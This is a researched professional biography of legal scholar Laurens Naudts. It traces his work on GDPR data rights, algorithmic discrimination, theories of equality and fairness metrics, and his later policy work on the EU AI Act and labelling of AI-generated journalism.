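# Laurens Naudts: a professional biography

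## Early research in Florence and Leuven, 2014 to 2022

Laurens Naudts is a Belgian legal scholar who studies how automated decisions create inequality and what European law can do about it. He spent his early career at the Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP), a research centre of the law faculty at KU Leuven in Belgium, completed a doctorate on equality there in 2023, and then moved to the University of Amsterdam. He studies algorithmic decision-making, the use of software to make, or help people make, decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire. He works on the overlap between non-discrimination law and data protection law, which, according to the Council of Europe, were for a long time the main legal basis in Europe for dealing with algorithmic discrimination. The Council and the EU adopted major legal instruments on AI itself only in 2024.

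### Posts in Florence, Leuven and Berlin

Naudts's public university profiles do not include where or when he studied law. The earliest post they list is at the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, part of the European University Institute in Florence, where he was a researcher in 2014, according to the Institute for Information Law's *Mr. L.P.A. Naudts*. He worked on "Strengthening Journalism in Europe: Tools, Networking, Training", a project the centre ran with Central European University. It was one of four pilot projects on media freedom that the European Commission supported that year. The four shared about €800,000 from a budget that the European Parliament had earmarked, according to *World Press Freedom Day*, an announcement for 3 May 2014.

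He joined CiTiP on 18 August 2014, according to researchportal.be's *Laurens Naudts*, his entry in the Flemish research register. The centre is large for a law faculty, with over 80 researchers working on intellectual property and the legal and ethical aspects of information technology, according to AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*. He had done more than three years of other research by the time his doctoral project began on 20 December 2017. In Leuven, he also took an active part in several national and EU-funded projects, the latter under the research programmes FP7 and Horizon 2020, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Laurens Naudts*, which does not name the projects. He was a research fellow at the institute, in Berlin, from July to September 2020, attached to two of its research groups.

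### Two bodies of law and one lender

*Meaningful Transparency through Data Rights* (Naudts, Dewitte and Ausloos, 2022) reviews the rights people have under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation, without giving a reason, whether it processes data about them. If it does, they can demand a copy and be told why the data is processed and who receives it. The organisation has a month to respond, and up to two more under strict conditions.

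Article 21 adds a right to object. An organisation that relies on its own "legitimate interests" to use someone's data must stop if that person objects, unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Article 22 limits decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only in certain cases, for instance with the person's explicit consent, and the person can then give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. If a bank employee signs off on the computer's decision but has no real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated.

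Non-discrimination law forbids discrimination on a list of protected grounds, such as sex or ethnic origin. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of such a ground, as when a bank refuses a loan because the applicant is a woman. Indirect discrimination arises when a seemingly neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies the rule cannot justify it. A bank that turned away all part-time workers might discriminate indirectly against women, who hold more of the part-time jobs. EU directives fix the grounds, and for some grounds they cover only employment. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list, but it mainly binds EU institutions and national authorities that apply EU law, so it is less useful against a private lender.

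A lender's software might find that people who apply after midnight repay less often, leading the lender to reject them. A claim of direct discrimination would fail because application time is not a protected ground. To claim indirect discrimination, an applicant would have to show that the rule disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic group, more than others. The applicant could not show this if the night-time applicants had nothing else in common, and may have no way of knowing if they did. Custers (2023) discusses the use of harmless-looking traits that stand in for protected ones, known as discrimination by proxy, in *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy*, a comparison of EU constitutions.

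The GDPR helps this applicant more. She can obtain her data and learn that the hour of her application was a factor. If no human took a real part in the refusal, she can have someone review it. But Articles 15, 21 and 22 give the reviewer no test for whether the hour is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan. Article 5 does require organisations to process data "fairly", and Naudts kept returning to the question of what that word requires during these years.

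Article 22 is also unclear about what counts as a decision, which Naudts and colleagues illustrated with a bank loan. Refusing the loan is clearly a decision, but when they wrote, it was uncertain whether the profile that led to the refusal was one too. The EU's Court of Justice answered part of the question in December 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

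### Data mining and criminal profiling

Naudts began working on the overlap between the two bodies of law within a year of arriving in Leuven. In 2015 he and Jef Ausloos, a data protection specialist and a frequent co-author since, contributed an abstract to the Data Power Conference in Sheffield. The University of Amsterdam's *L.P.A. (Laurens) Naudts* lists it as "Erasing Discrimination in Data Mining. Who Would Object?" The title refers to two data-protection rights, erasure and objection, and suggests that a person might use them to fight discrimination. "Who would object?" is also a practical question, because the night-time applicant who is refused without explanation does not know that the hour mattered. In a 2018 article, Ausloos and Pierre Dewitte, another of Naudts's regular co-authors, argued that people can hardly object to the use of their data, or have it erased, unless they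 know what an organisation holds and how it uses it.

Naudts next wrote a chapter of his own, *How Machine Learning Generates Unfair Inequalities*, for a volume in the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference series. The Flemish register dates it to 2018 and the Weizenbaum Institute to 2019. The rest of the title adds that data protection instruments "may help" to mitigate those inequalities. Both parts of the title matter for the lender. "Unfair inequalities" is a broader term than "discrimination" in the legal sense, and can include people who lose out because of a trait that is on no list of protected traits. "May help" is a modest claim, about as much as the GDPR can support in a case like hers.

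Naudts then looked at the police. When they process data to prevent or investigate crime, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. It forbids profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Naudts (2020) examined this area in *Criminal Profiling and Non-Discrimination*, a chapter in a 2019 book that appeared online the following January. The chapter starts from the wide discretion that police and intelligence agencies have, which is meant to keep them independent and effective. Large-scale data analysis now lets them build profiles of likely offenders and use these to predict crime, spot it as it happens or investigate it afterwards.

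Naudts observed that agencies generally see profiling as promising and so invest in it, whether or not it is scientifically sound. This is worrying even without bias, since people singled out by a worthless profile suffer for nothing. The chapter, however, covers only one risk of profiling, discrimination. Here the directive has much the same weakness as the equality directives, because its ban also depends on a list of groups. A profile based on how often people change their SIM card would fall outside the ban's wording unless it turned out to burden one of those groups.

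### What fairness requires

Naudts was wary of falling back on a general duty of fairness if the lists are too short. His blog post *Algorithmic Governance*, which he wrote as a doctoral researcher, responds to guidelines on trustworthy AI from a high-level expert group. The guidelines split fairness into a substantive part (a just distribution of benefits and costs, and freedom from bias, discrimination and stigma) and a procedural part (the chance to contest automated decisions and seek redress).

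Naudts objected that policy debates treat fairness mainly as a matter of equality, as if everyone agreed on what equality meant. Philosophers have defended many versions of it, including simple equality, equality of opportunity, and the view that people should not be worse off through bad luck. Other theories of justice put a different value first. Libertarians hold that people own themselves, which supports strong rights over one's own data. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, care most that nobody lives under another's domination, and can object to pervasive profiling on that ground. These values can conflict, since more liberty may mean less equality. Naudts asked policy makers to make their choices public, and did not rank the values himself.

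The variety of definitions also suits companies, because a firm can go "ethics shopping" and adopt whichever one its product already meets. Naudts added a warning from Solon Barocas, a researcher on fairness in machine learning, about companies that treat unfairness as mere inaccuracy. Such companies can then respond by collecting more data, which they want anyway because accuracy is profitable. On that view, the night-time lender could answer a complaint about fairness by collecting still more information on its applicants.

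Naudts thought that settling on one criterion in law would work against ethics shopping, but he opposed doing so. Nobody yet knows the long-term effects of large-scale automated decisions, so he preferred an open concept that can be re-evaluated from time to time. This is reasonable advice for a legislator, but less useful to someone who has just been refused a loan and wants to know whether the refusal was lawful. The post does not propose who should do the re-evaluating.

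On 27 January 2020, Naudts took a more legal approach to fairness in a Barcelona session with Ausloos and Damian Clifford, starting from the fairness principle already in the GDPR. Ausloos and Clifford had published an article on that principle two years earlier. *What does 'fairness' mean in (data protection) law?* appears as an invited tutorial in the *2020 Program Schedule* of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a meeting on the social effects of computing systems. According to the tutorial's description, lawyers often deal with the principle in shorthand. The explicit side of the principle concerns openness when organisations collect data. The implicit side is a balancing of interests, both before any processing, when the organisation needs a valid legal ground such as consent or a contract, and afterwards, when people use rights such as the right to object.

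Participants had to advise a fictional company, IoEverything, on a voice assistant and a smart fridge. The assistant listens constantly for its trigger word, so it may also record visitors. The fridge tracks what a household eats and suggests a balanced diet, but the company later wants to add advertising, automatic ordering and promotions from an expensive organic supermarket whose shops are all in affluent areas. An interested health insurer would charge more to people who eat fatty food and reward those who buy premium organic products. The company plans to make both the advertising and the insurance link compulsory.

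Poorer families would probably pay more for insurance, although no rule in the scheme mentions income. The contents of a fridge are not a protected ground, and neither is the hour of a loan application. Data protection law gives the family some basis for a challenge, because the company needs a legal ground for each use of the data, and consent to a feature that nobody can switch off is doubtful. It is harder to use that law to address whether the higher premium is itself unfair.

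### Data rights in practice

Naudts took part in a joint study by CiTiP and Mintlab, a social science group at KU Leuven. According to researchportal.be's *Algorithmic Transparency & Accountability in Practice*, the study aimed to test compliance with the GDPR's "right to an explanation" and to build a prototype that makes algorithms understandable to ordinary people. *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability in Practice (ATAP)*, by Naudts, Dewitte and colleagues, applied these aims to news recommender systems, software that selects and ranks what each reader sees. *Tell Me What You Know* (Monteiro Krebs, Alvarado Rodriguez, Dewitte and colleagues, 2019), which Naudts co-wrote, gave initial results at a computing conference in Glasgow. Much of the paper was a list of gaps in existing research, including how to meet the GDPR through user-centred design and how to build values into such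 a system.

Scholars disagreed on whether the right to an explanation existed. The phrase comes from Recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its "envisaged" consequences. "Envisaged" refers to the future, which suggests a general description of the system given in advance. In their 2022 chapter, Naudts and colleagues found this reading odd, because a person who later filed an access request would then learn nothing new. They also pointed out that a right to contest a decision is hard to use without knowing the reasons for it. Human review also helps little if the reviewer only confirms the result without explaining why.

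The chapter argues more broadly that transparency rights do more than provide information. They let people check whether an organisation obeys the law, and they can shift some power away from those who hold the data. How well this works depends on the person's aims, how courts and regulators interpret the law, and the technology and other parties involved. For example, a reader of a news site may only want to know which kinds of data the site collects, which a clear overview can tell her, but a driver who loses pay because of a score needs much more.

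In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on requests from drivers for the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. Ola used software to impose penalties and deductions, and the court held that this was a fully automated decision with a significant effect. It ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the company had handled their data correctly and lawfully.

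The court's ruling on an "earning profile", which Ola could use to award bonuses, mattered more to the chapter's argument. The court did not think a bonus serious enough to bring in Article 22, but it held that drivers could use the ordinary right of access to see the data behind the profile and the segments in which Ola had placed them. It reached a similar conclusion about a score for the probability of fraud. The access right was therefore useful where the special rules on automated decisions did not apply. However, where a platform had already handed over data, the court accepted that a further request for everything could be too vague, and that the driver might have to specify what he was looking for.

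## The doctoral thesis on equality and the papers that followed, 2017 to 2025

Data rights can show a driver or a borrower how a company scored them, but they contain no test of whether the scoring was just. Naudts looked for one in the idea of equality, the subject of his doctoral thesis. The project he had begun in December 2017 ran until 23 January 2023 on KU Leuven's own funds, according to researchportal.be. The register lists Anton Vedder and Stefan Sottiaux as authors alongside Naudts, without giving their roles. They were probably his supervisors, since the online copy of the thesis, *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?* (Naudts, 2023), dated February 2025, names only Naudts as author. Vedder and Naudts had already written a Dutch-language chapter on AI and the principle of equality in 2020, and Sottiaux had published an article on that principle in 2008.

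The project earlier covered both equality and data protection, according to the author's note under *Algorithmic Governance*. Only equality appears in the thesis's subtitle, "Reconsidering the Concept of Equality for the Regulation of Algorithmically Guided Decision-Making".

### A model with three dimensions

In *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?* Naudts groups the many meanings of equality into three dimensions. The moral dimension is equal concern and respect for each person. The socio-relational dimension is equal standing in society and in people's dealings with one another. The distributive dimension is equal access to the goods that matter for justice, such as income or education. Naudts wants to combine in one model what philosophers call distributive theories of equality, which are mainly about who gets which goods and opportunities, and relational theories, which are mainly about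 whether people stand and treat one another as equals.

He uses the model first to identify the harms that algorithms can cause, and then to examine European equality law, meaning the law of the EU and of the Council of Europe. He puts three questions to that law:

- Whom does it protect?
- Against which inequalities does it protect them?
- How do courts review a measure when equality competes with other values?

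He then uses narrower ideas to give the dimensions more content. These are domination and oppression on the relational side, and primary goods and capabilities on the distributive side. "Primary goods" is the philosopher John Rawls's term for what every citizen needs (basic rights, income, the social bases of self-respect), and capabilities are what a person is really able to do and be.

The question of whom the law protects is hardest to answer for algorithms, because software can sort people by any pattern in the data, not only by protected grounds. In a later paper, Naudts calls the resulting groups "aggregates". Employers and lenders have always classified people, but he thinks automation has changed two things. Software applies a category to everyone in the same way, and other organisations can store, share and reuse it. Software also finds categories that no human would have thought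 of. For example, people who apply for loans after midnight can try another bank if one clerk distrusts them, but not if every lender buys the same score that counts against them. They then become a new disadvantaged group.

An example invented for this report shows how the dimensions differ. A hospital gets 2,000 applications for 50 reception jobs. It ranks the applicants with software trained on the records of the receptionists who stayed longest. The software marks down applicants who have gaps in their employment or who needed more than one sitting to fill in the form.

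The distributive problem is who gets the interviews. If more women than men have taken time out to care for relatives, fewer women get interviews, and those rejected lose the wages and the later jobs this one could have led to. The relational problem is the hospital's idea of a good receptionist, in which years spent caring for a child count as a defect. Applicants had no say in that idea and cannot challenge it. The moral problem is whether the hospital has taken each applicant seriously as a person. A woman who paused while filling in the form because her baby woke up has lost marks over a correlation that nobody at the hospital has looked into.

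Suppose the hospital then adjusts the ranking so that men and women get interviews at the same rate. This removes most of the distributive gap between the sexes, but it does not help a father with a gap in his career or anyone who filled in the form in two sittings. The law also helps only some applicants. A woman could claim indirect discrimination over the career gaps, and the hospital would have to show that the penalty serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. But the people who took two sittings, like the night-time loan applicants, have no protected ground to rely on.

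### Oppression and domination

Naudts developed the relational side in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024), a paper for the ACM fairness conference in Rio de Janeiro. The paper draws partly on the thesis and applies the work of Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher who objected to treating justice as purely a matter of distribution. For Young, a just society lets people learn and use skills in settings where others recognise them. She called this self-development, and oppression blocks it. A just society also lets people take part in setting the rules they live under, which she called self-determination and which domination blocks.

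Exploitation, one of the five forms of oppression Young described, means that one group works under the control and for the benefit of another. Naudts's main example is the workers in low-income countries who label violent and sexual material, often with little psychological support, so that users elsewhere get a cleaner product. Payment per task pushes them to look at more of it. He also cites 2022 reporting that Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that ties accounts to biometric data, had recruited test users in poor communities without proper consent, and that most of them were not the people it meant to serve.

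Powerlessness means having no authority over the rules one lives under, not even through someone else. Naudts suggests that the digital society may have produced a new class of powerless people, those with no say in what data others collect or how they use it. He applies the label cautiously, because people who did not grow up with digital technology may be missing from the data but still have political influence, while people in poverty often lack both political influence and representation in the data.

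Marginalisation is exclusion from social and economic life. Street Bump, an app in Boston, used the motion sensors in residents' phones to report potholes. Poorer residents were less likely to own a smartphone, and among older residents ownership could be as low as 16%, so the data missed many of the people with the fewest resources. Collecting more data does not always solve this, because sex workers, drug users and political dissidents can have good reasons to stay out of a database. Naudts insists that their interests still count. Welfare claimants, by contrast, have to give up their privacy to get any help.

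In cultural imperialism, a dominant group's experience becomes the norm and everyone else is treated as deviating from it. Airport body scanners built around two standard bodies, male and female, flag trans travellers as a security threat. The invasive search that can follow is Naudts's example of violence, the last of Young's five forms of oppression. A glitch could get any traveller searched, but trans travellers come to expect it, and some may avoid flying. Young considers violence oppression when the social setting makes it possible and even acceptable.

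Domination is exposure to arbitrary interference, whether or not anyone interferes. A company that can change its online service's algorithm whenever it likes dominates its users in this sense, even if it never makes a change. This explains why Naudts values enforceable consumer and data protection law, which limits what the company could do as well as what it does.

Naudts does not call aggregates oppressed. Young reserved that word for social groups, whose members share a history and a position in society and face barriers that reinforce one another in every part of life. The hospital's two-sitting applicants face one barrier, but Naudts thinks they still deserve protection and suggests calling them digitally vulnerable, a term from Natali Helberger and others. The distinction is sensible because it keeps the most attention and money for the people who face the most barriers, but it leaves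 open how strong a claim to protection digitally vulnerable people have.

### Who decides

Naudts's recommendations come from Young's model of democracy. He wants designers and officials to start with "who" questions, which he takes from the book *Data Feminism*: who decides, who benefits, who remains overlooked, and whose view is treated as normal. Whole organisations should ask these questions, rather than leaving them to one ethics department. He also argues that people whom a system affects should have a real part in shaping it and be free to conclude that nobody should build it.

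He expects companies to abuse this. A firm may invite people in, use their ideas and give them nothing in return, or treat a call for diversity as permission to collect more data. So he also wants lawmakers to make organisations document and publish who makes the decisions about a system, and to give people ways to contest those decisions. He wants the law to help civil society groups organise, since few individuals have time to study every system that affects them. He cites LAION-5B, a large set of images and text for training AI, as a failure to listen. Its makers took it offline in 2023 after reports of harmful content, although researchers had published similar warnings in 2021.

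### Speeding fines and the limits of procedure

Naudts returned to fairness with Vedder in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (Naudts and Vedder, 2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven. They distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns how someone makes a decision, from substantive fairness, which concerns the goal or outcome the decision should serve.

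On a common procedural view, a decision is fair if it is not arbitrary. Naudts and Vedder consider three meanings of "arbitrary" from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman: unpredictable, free of any prior rules, and irrational. Software avoids all three fairly easily, because it applies its rules consistently and can find a correlation to justify almost any distinction. A welfare system could therefore be predictable, consistent and backed by data, and still do the most damage to people who were already badly off.

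They use their speeding example to make a related point about impartiality. Software sends the same fine to every driver who breaks the limit. This rightly prevents favours for politicians, but it also rules out leniency for a driver rushing to the hospital to see a sick relative. Treating those two drivers alike is a choice about which facts matter. So is an employer's decision to ignore sex and ethnicity and look only at "merit", because people's chances to acquire merit differ. People plan their lives around rules, so consistency has some value under any theory of justice, and Naudts and Vedder do not conclude that officials should bend the rules whenever they dislike a result.

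For the substance, they begin with Rawls, whose difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, once everyone has basic liberties and fair opportunities. A regulator choosing between two designs could use it to pick the one that does more for the worst off. The chapter then adds the relational objection that people can have equal political rights on paper and still lack an equal say if prejudice stops others from listening to them.

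### The dispute over fairness metrics

Computer scientists have tried to measure fairness with metrics that compare a system's results across groups, but these metrics often conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the records show 60 of the men and 40 of the women as qualified. Software that picks exactly those people makes no mistakes about either sex. It satisfies "equalised odds", which requires equal error rates, but fails "demographic parity", which requires equal selection rates. To pick 50 of each, the employer must reject 10 of the 60 qualified men, while accepting all 40 qualified women and 10 whom the records show as unqualified.

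Which result is fairer depends partly on how reliable the records are. If past managers underrated women, the figure of 40 is too low and equal selection may be fairer. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that each metric contains an assumption about such records. Unlike demographic parity, equalised odds allows the recorded facts to justify unequal results.

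Naudts also has broader objections to fairness metrics. A metric covers one decision at one moment and leaves out people who lacked the schooling, money or confidence to apply. Metrics also mostly count goods, so they miss how a system treats people. He considers software that classifies people as beautiful or ugly demeaning in itself, even with equal error rates. Workers in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI for little pay, and Naudts and Vedder doubt that a system is fair if its biases were removed this way.

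He is right not to reject metrics altogether, and he and Vedder call the technical work "laudable". The complaint about people who never applied is a good argument against relying on metrics alone. But it applies equally to a law against discrimination in hiring, and that law's failure to fix the schools is not a reason to repeal it.

*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis et al., 2024), presented at the same conference, defended the use of such corrections on legal grounds. The EU's Court of Justice is strict about quotas. An employer may prefer a woman only to break a tie between equally qualified candidates, and must leave room for exceptions. Lowering the pass mark for women could therefore be unlawful. But the paper argues that many corrections do not favour anyone, because adjusting for old prejudice in the data only prevents discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights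 took a similar view of the dating app Breeze, and found that the company had to stop its algorithm from disadvantaging dark-skinned and non-Dutch users.

An example in the same paper fits Naudts's argument very well. Austria's employment service used software to predict who would find work, and gave less support to people with the best and worst prospects. Sweden used statistical profiles to give more help to people with the worst prospects. No fairness metric could settle which policy is right, because the disagreement is about what an employment service is for.

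### How far the law reaches

*Data-Driven Inequality and Discrimination* (Naudts and Corrêa, 2024) is a chapter Naudts wrote with Ana Maria Corrêa for a book on the consistency of European technology regulation. Policy makers have made equality and non-discrimination guiding principles for AI, and the chapter examines whether Council of Europe and EU law is robust enough for that role.

The two systems differ in whom they protect. The EU directives have fixed lists of grounds, while the list in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main treaty, ends with "other status". That phrase could in principle include an aggregate, though the article only covers the enjoyment of the Convention's own rights. The Council of Europe has since adopted a recommendation specifically on equality and AI, on 4 March 2026.

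Weerts and colleagues share much of Naudts's diagnosis of EU law. The directives do not cover disadvantage based on income, and for goods and services they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. The Court has also failed to recognise discrimination that arises only where two grounds meet, such as age and sexual orientation. It sets no numerical threshold for disadvantage, so a company cannot derive a pass mark for its software from the rulings. The Court found that a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits disadvantaged far more women than men. In another case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a requirement, and the gap did not appear large enough to the Court.

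But they are more hopeful than Naudts about what existing law can do. They think it suits cases that closely resemble human discrimination, such as Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which marked down CVs that mentioned women's clubs or colleges. They also note that the Court has applied the EU Charter's non-discrimination article, which has an open-ended list of grounds, between private parties. This makes the Charter somewhat more useful against a private lender than its main purpose suggests, provided the case falls within EU law.

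In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) reads the same article as covering only the characteristics it lists, which would leave aggregates with no protection under the Charter. The article's wording, "any ground such as", supports the reading by Weerts and colleagues.

### From proposals to rules

Meding focuses on how the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, deals with bias in "high-risk" systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring software. The Act does not define bias, and because fairness metrics conflict, a company can choose the one that makes its product look best, a practice known as "fairness hacking". Years earlier, Naudts had warned of much the same practice, which he called "ethics shopping". Meding expects the technical standards now being prepared to make the rules clearer. Naudts and Vedder object that the Act gives a great deal of power to companies and to opaque standards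 bodies.

Both have a point. A standard that fixed the metric would make it harder to pick whichever one gives a favourable result. But choosing between equal selection and equal error rates is a political decision, and a closed committee is poorly suited to making it.

None of this has had a real test yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 moved the start of these duties for many systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). DLA Piper notes that employment systems are among those affected. The amendments also widen the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only where this is "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That limit partly addresses Naudts's worry about fairness being used as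 an excuse for collecting data.

His own proposals are less specific than rules of this kind. The duty to publish who decided what is nearly specific enough for a legislator to draft. He also calls for inclusion, but does not specify which systems need it, how many people a company must consult, or what happens if it ignores them. Naudts describes the 2024 paper as mainly theoretical and says future research should involve the people affected more closely.

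Weerts and colleagues propose a positive duty to prevent discrimination, which developers could start acting on now. Developers would have to justify predicting an outcome that is linked to a protected characteristic, take account of differences in accuracy between groups, and justify how they turn predictions into decisions. Because the duty is meant to prevent unlawful discrimination, it would do more for the women in the hospital example than for the people who filled in the form in two sittings. Under Naudts's proposals, those people would learn who had set up the ranking and have a way to complain, but whoever heard the complaint would still need a rule for deciding it.

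## Work in Amsterdam on the AI Act and journalism, from 2023

Naudts moved to the University of Amsterdam in early 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. He probably started after his doctoral project ended and before 31 March, about two months later, when the first Amsterdam event on his university profile took place. The Institute for Information Law (IViR), part of the university's law faculty, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at IViR and the AI, Media and Democracy Lab. He stayed connected to Leuven as an affiliated senior researcher at CiTiP, according to his author page at *Internet Policy Review*.

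The Lab studies how AI affects the role of the media in a democracy. It works with journalists, media companies, designers and citizens on AI applications and on legal and ethical frameworks for using them. The Dutch Research Council funds it from November 2022 to October 2027, according to the Center for Politics and Communication's *AI, Media & Democracy Lab (ELSA Lab)*.

Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology at Amsterdam, has co-written most of Naudts's work there. In spring 2023 she and Naudts helped organise three public discussions on generative AI, and in January 2024 an event on what the AI Act means for the media. They have since written policy texts, journalism studies and a proposal on recommender systems together. Stanislaw Piasecki, another postdoctoral legal researcher, joined them on several of these. Two communication scholars, Sophie Morosoli and Claes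 de Vreese, brought surveys and focus groups, which Naudts's work on equality had lacked. Morosoli wrote her doctorate on how individuals spread misinformation online, according to the Center for Politics and Communication's *dr. Sophie Morosoli*. De Vreese, a professor of political communication, co-directs the Lab.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as recruitment, come with duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Many of these duties do not apply until December 2027. For some other uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. The Act imposes almost no duties on most remaining uses.

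General-purpose AI does not fit this scheme well, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how the popularity of ChatGPT surprised EU legislators in 2023, when the draft Act was already two years old. The legislators added separate duties for providers of such models, and these duties have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, inform the businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

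Article 50 contains the transparency rules. The Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC, 2026) warns that people often confuse two of them. Under Article 50(2), companies that build generative AI must mark its output in a form that other software can detect. Article 50(4) requires organisations that use AI, such as newspapers, to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to MJRC's *Who has to say it was AI?*, this rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

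For example, a regional newspaper that has a language model write an article about the council's budget must label the article unless an editor checks it before it goes online.

### Proposals on general-purpose AI

In July 2023 the Lab and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that campaigns on automated decisions, held a workshop in Amsterdam for academics and activists. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023) contains the resulting recommendations, which the university credits to Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, Helberger and the workshop as a whole. Naudts was one of the 21 participants, who did not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

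The recommendations largely address imbalances of power. The provider of a model can often dictate terms to the businesses that build on it, and the people affected at the end of the chain can see very little of it. The workshop paper therefore recommended that regulators check whether contracts between providers and these businesses are fair. It also recommended that providers and deployers (the organisations that use the AI) assess the effects on fundamental rights and the environment, publish the results and have independent auditors check the assessments.

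The paper also proposed many individual rights. People could demand an explanation, speak to a human, object to a system being used on them, and refuse to let their interactions be used as training data. They could use these rights against any company in the chain. If the hospital that ranks job applicants had bought a system built on another company's model, a rejected applicant could go to either of them without first working out which one caused the problem. If the harm was plausible, the company would have to prove that it had done all it reasonably could to prevent it.

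The final Act includes some of the workshop paper's recommendations. It defines a general-purpose model by what the model can do, not by what the provider intended. It also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing how they will share information and help, as CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, explains. The workshop paper had recommended mutual assistance outside high-risk uses as well.

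The Act leaves out most of the rest. Only some deployers, mainly public bodies and certain banks and insurers, have to assess effects on fundamental rights. Providers of general-purpose models have to document the models' energy use but not assess their wider environmental impact. Organisations can bring collective actions on behalf of consumers, but the Act gives individuals no general right to object and does not reverse the burden of proof.

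By November 2023 the negotiations were in trouble. On 20 November Helberger and Naudts responded with an AlgorithmWatch op-ed, *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), written with Müller, Bettina Berendt, Nicholas Diakopoulos, Matthias Spielkamp, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann and Sophie Weerts, a Lausanne law professor (not the Weerts of the papers on fairness metrics). They accused some large member states, above all Germany, France and Italy, of being willing to let the whole Act fail, presumably to protect companies such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

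They mainly criticized a compromise from Spain, which then held the Council presidency. It reserved the strict duties for "high-impact" models, meaning those trained on large amounts of data that performed well above average. The eight found these terms vague and thought size was a poor measure of harm. A malicious user can do a lot of damage with an average model, and a large model may be safer if its developers choose the data well. They also objected that providers could escape responsibility by forbidding harmful uses in their terms and making a reasonable effort to detect abuse. The compromise put off monitoring systemic risks until models became more powerful, although the exploitation of data workers, one of Naudts's own examples of oppression, was already happening.

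They wanted each company to answer for what it controls. The provider would be responsible for matters such as training data and working conditions, and the deployer for how it used the model.

Negotiators reached a deal the next month. The computing threshold settles the complaint about vagueness, because a company can count operations. But it doesn't address the stronger objection, since the amount of computing is a poor guide to who might get hurt. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a summary of an issue paper on the Act, adds that the threshold could lock in particular technologies and business models. However, the Commission can also add models below the threshold to the group, based partly on how many users they have.

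The eight had also objected that the compromise left civil society and affected groups out of the talks on best practice. Civil society groups did take part in drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in 2025. This voluntary code helps providers comply while outside bodies work on technical standards (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). Taking part gives these groups more influence than the Spanish text would have, but much still depends on the standards bodies, which the workshop paper had criticised for giving industry too much weight.

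The last of the joint texts, "The Amsterdam Paper" of 2024, made recommendations for the "technical finalisation" of the rules on general-purpose AI. Helberger, Naudts and Piasecki head a list of more than 20 authors, most of whom took part in the 2023 workshop, according to the University of Amsterdam. It is probably the fuller version promised in the workshop paper. Naudts and three colleagues later cited the 2024 paper for the principle that information should give people more control as well as inform them. The Act's preamble reflects this principle to a small extent, since its description of transparency includes telling affected people about their rights, but Article 50 itself gives news readers no new rights.

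### What readers want from a label

Naudts gave two talks titled "A Right to Authentic Communication?" in September 2023, and in at least one of them he critiqued the Act's transparency rules. *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli, Helberger and Naudts, 2024) took up the same subject, combining a legal analysis of Article 50 with an experiment on Dutch news readers.

The legal part mostly concerns the scope of the exemption for edited text. Nearly everything a newspaper publishes is under some editorial control, so a broad reading of the exemption would leave almost nothing to label. Piasecki and colleagues propose that it should apply only if an editor substantially transforms the text, and not if the editor just checks facts or paraphrases. They argue that readers should know who wrote even an accurate article, because readers may trust some authors more than others.

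This would close the gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. The exemption applies to "AI-generated content" that a human has reviewed, which implies that the text is still AI-generated after review. An article that an editor had thoroughly rewritten would not need an exemption.

In the experiment, 227 people saw a headline about either a donation to a museum or rising immigration, with a label attributing the article to a human journalist or to AI. The statistical tests cover 207 people, about 50 in each of the four groups, so they could easily have missed small effects.

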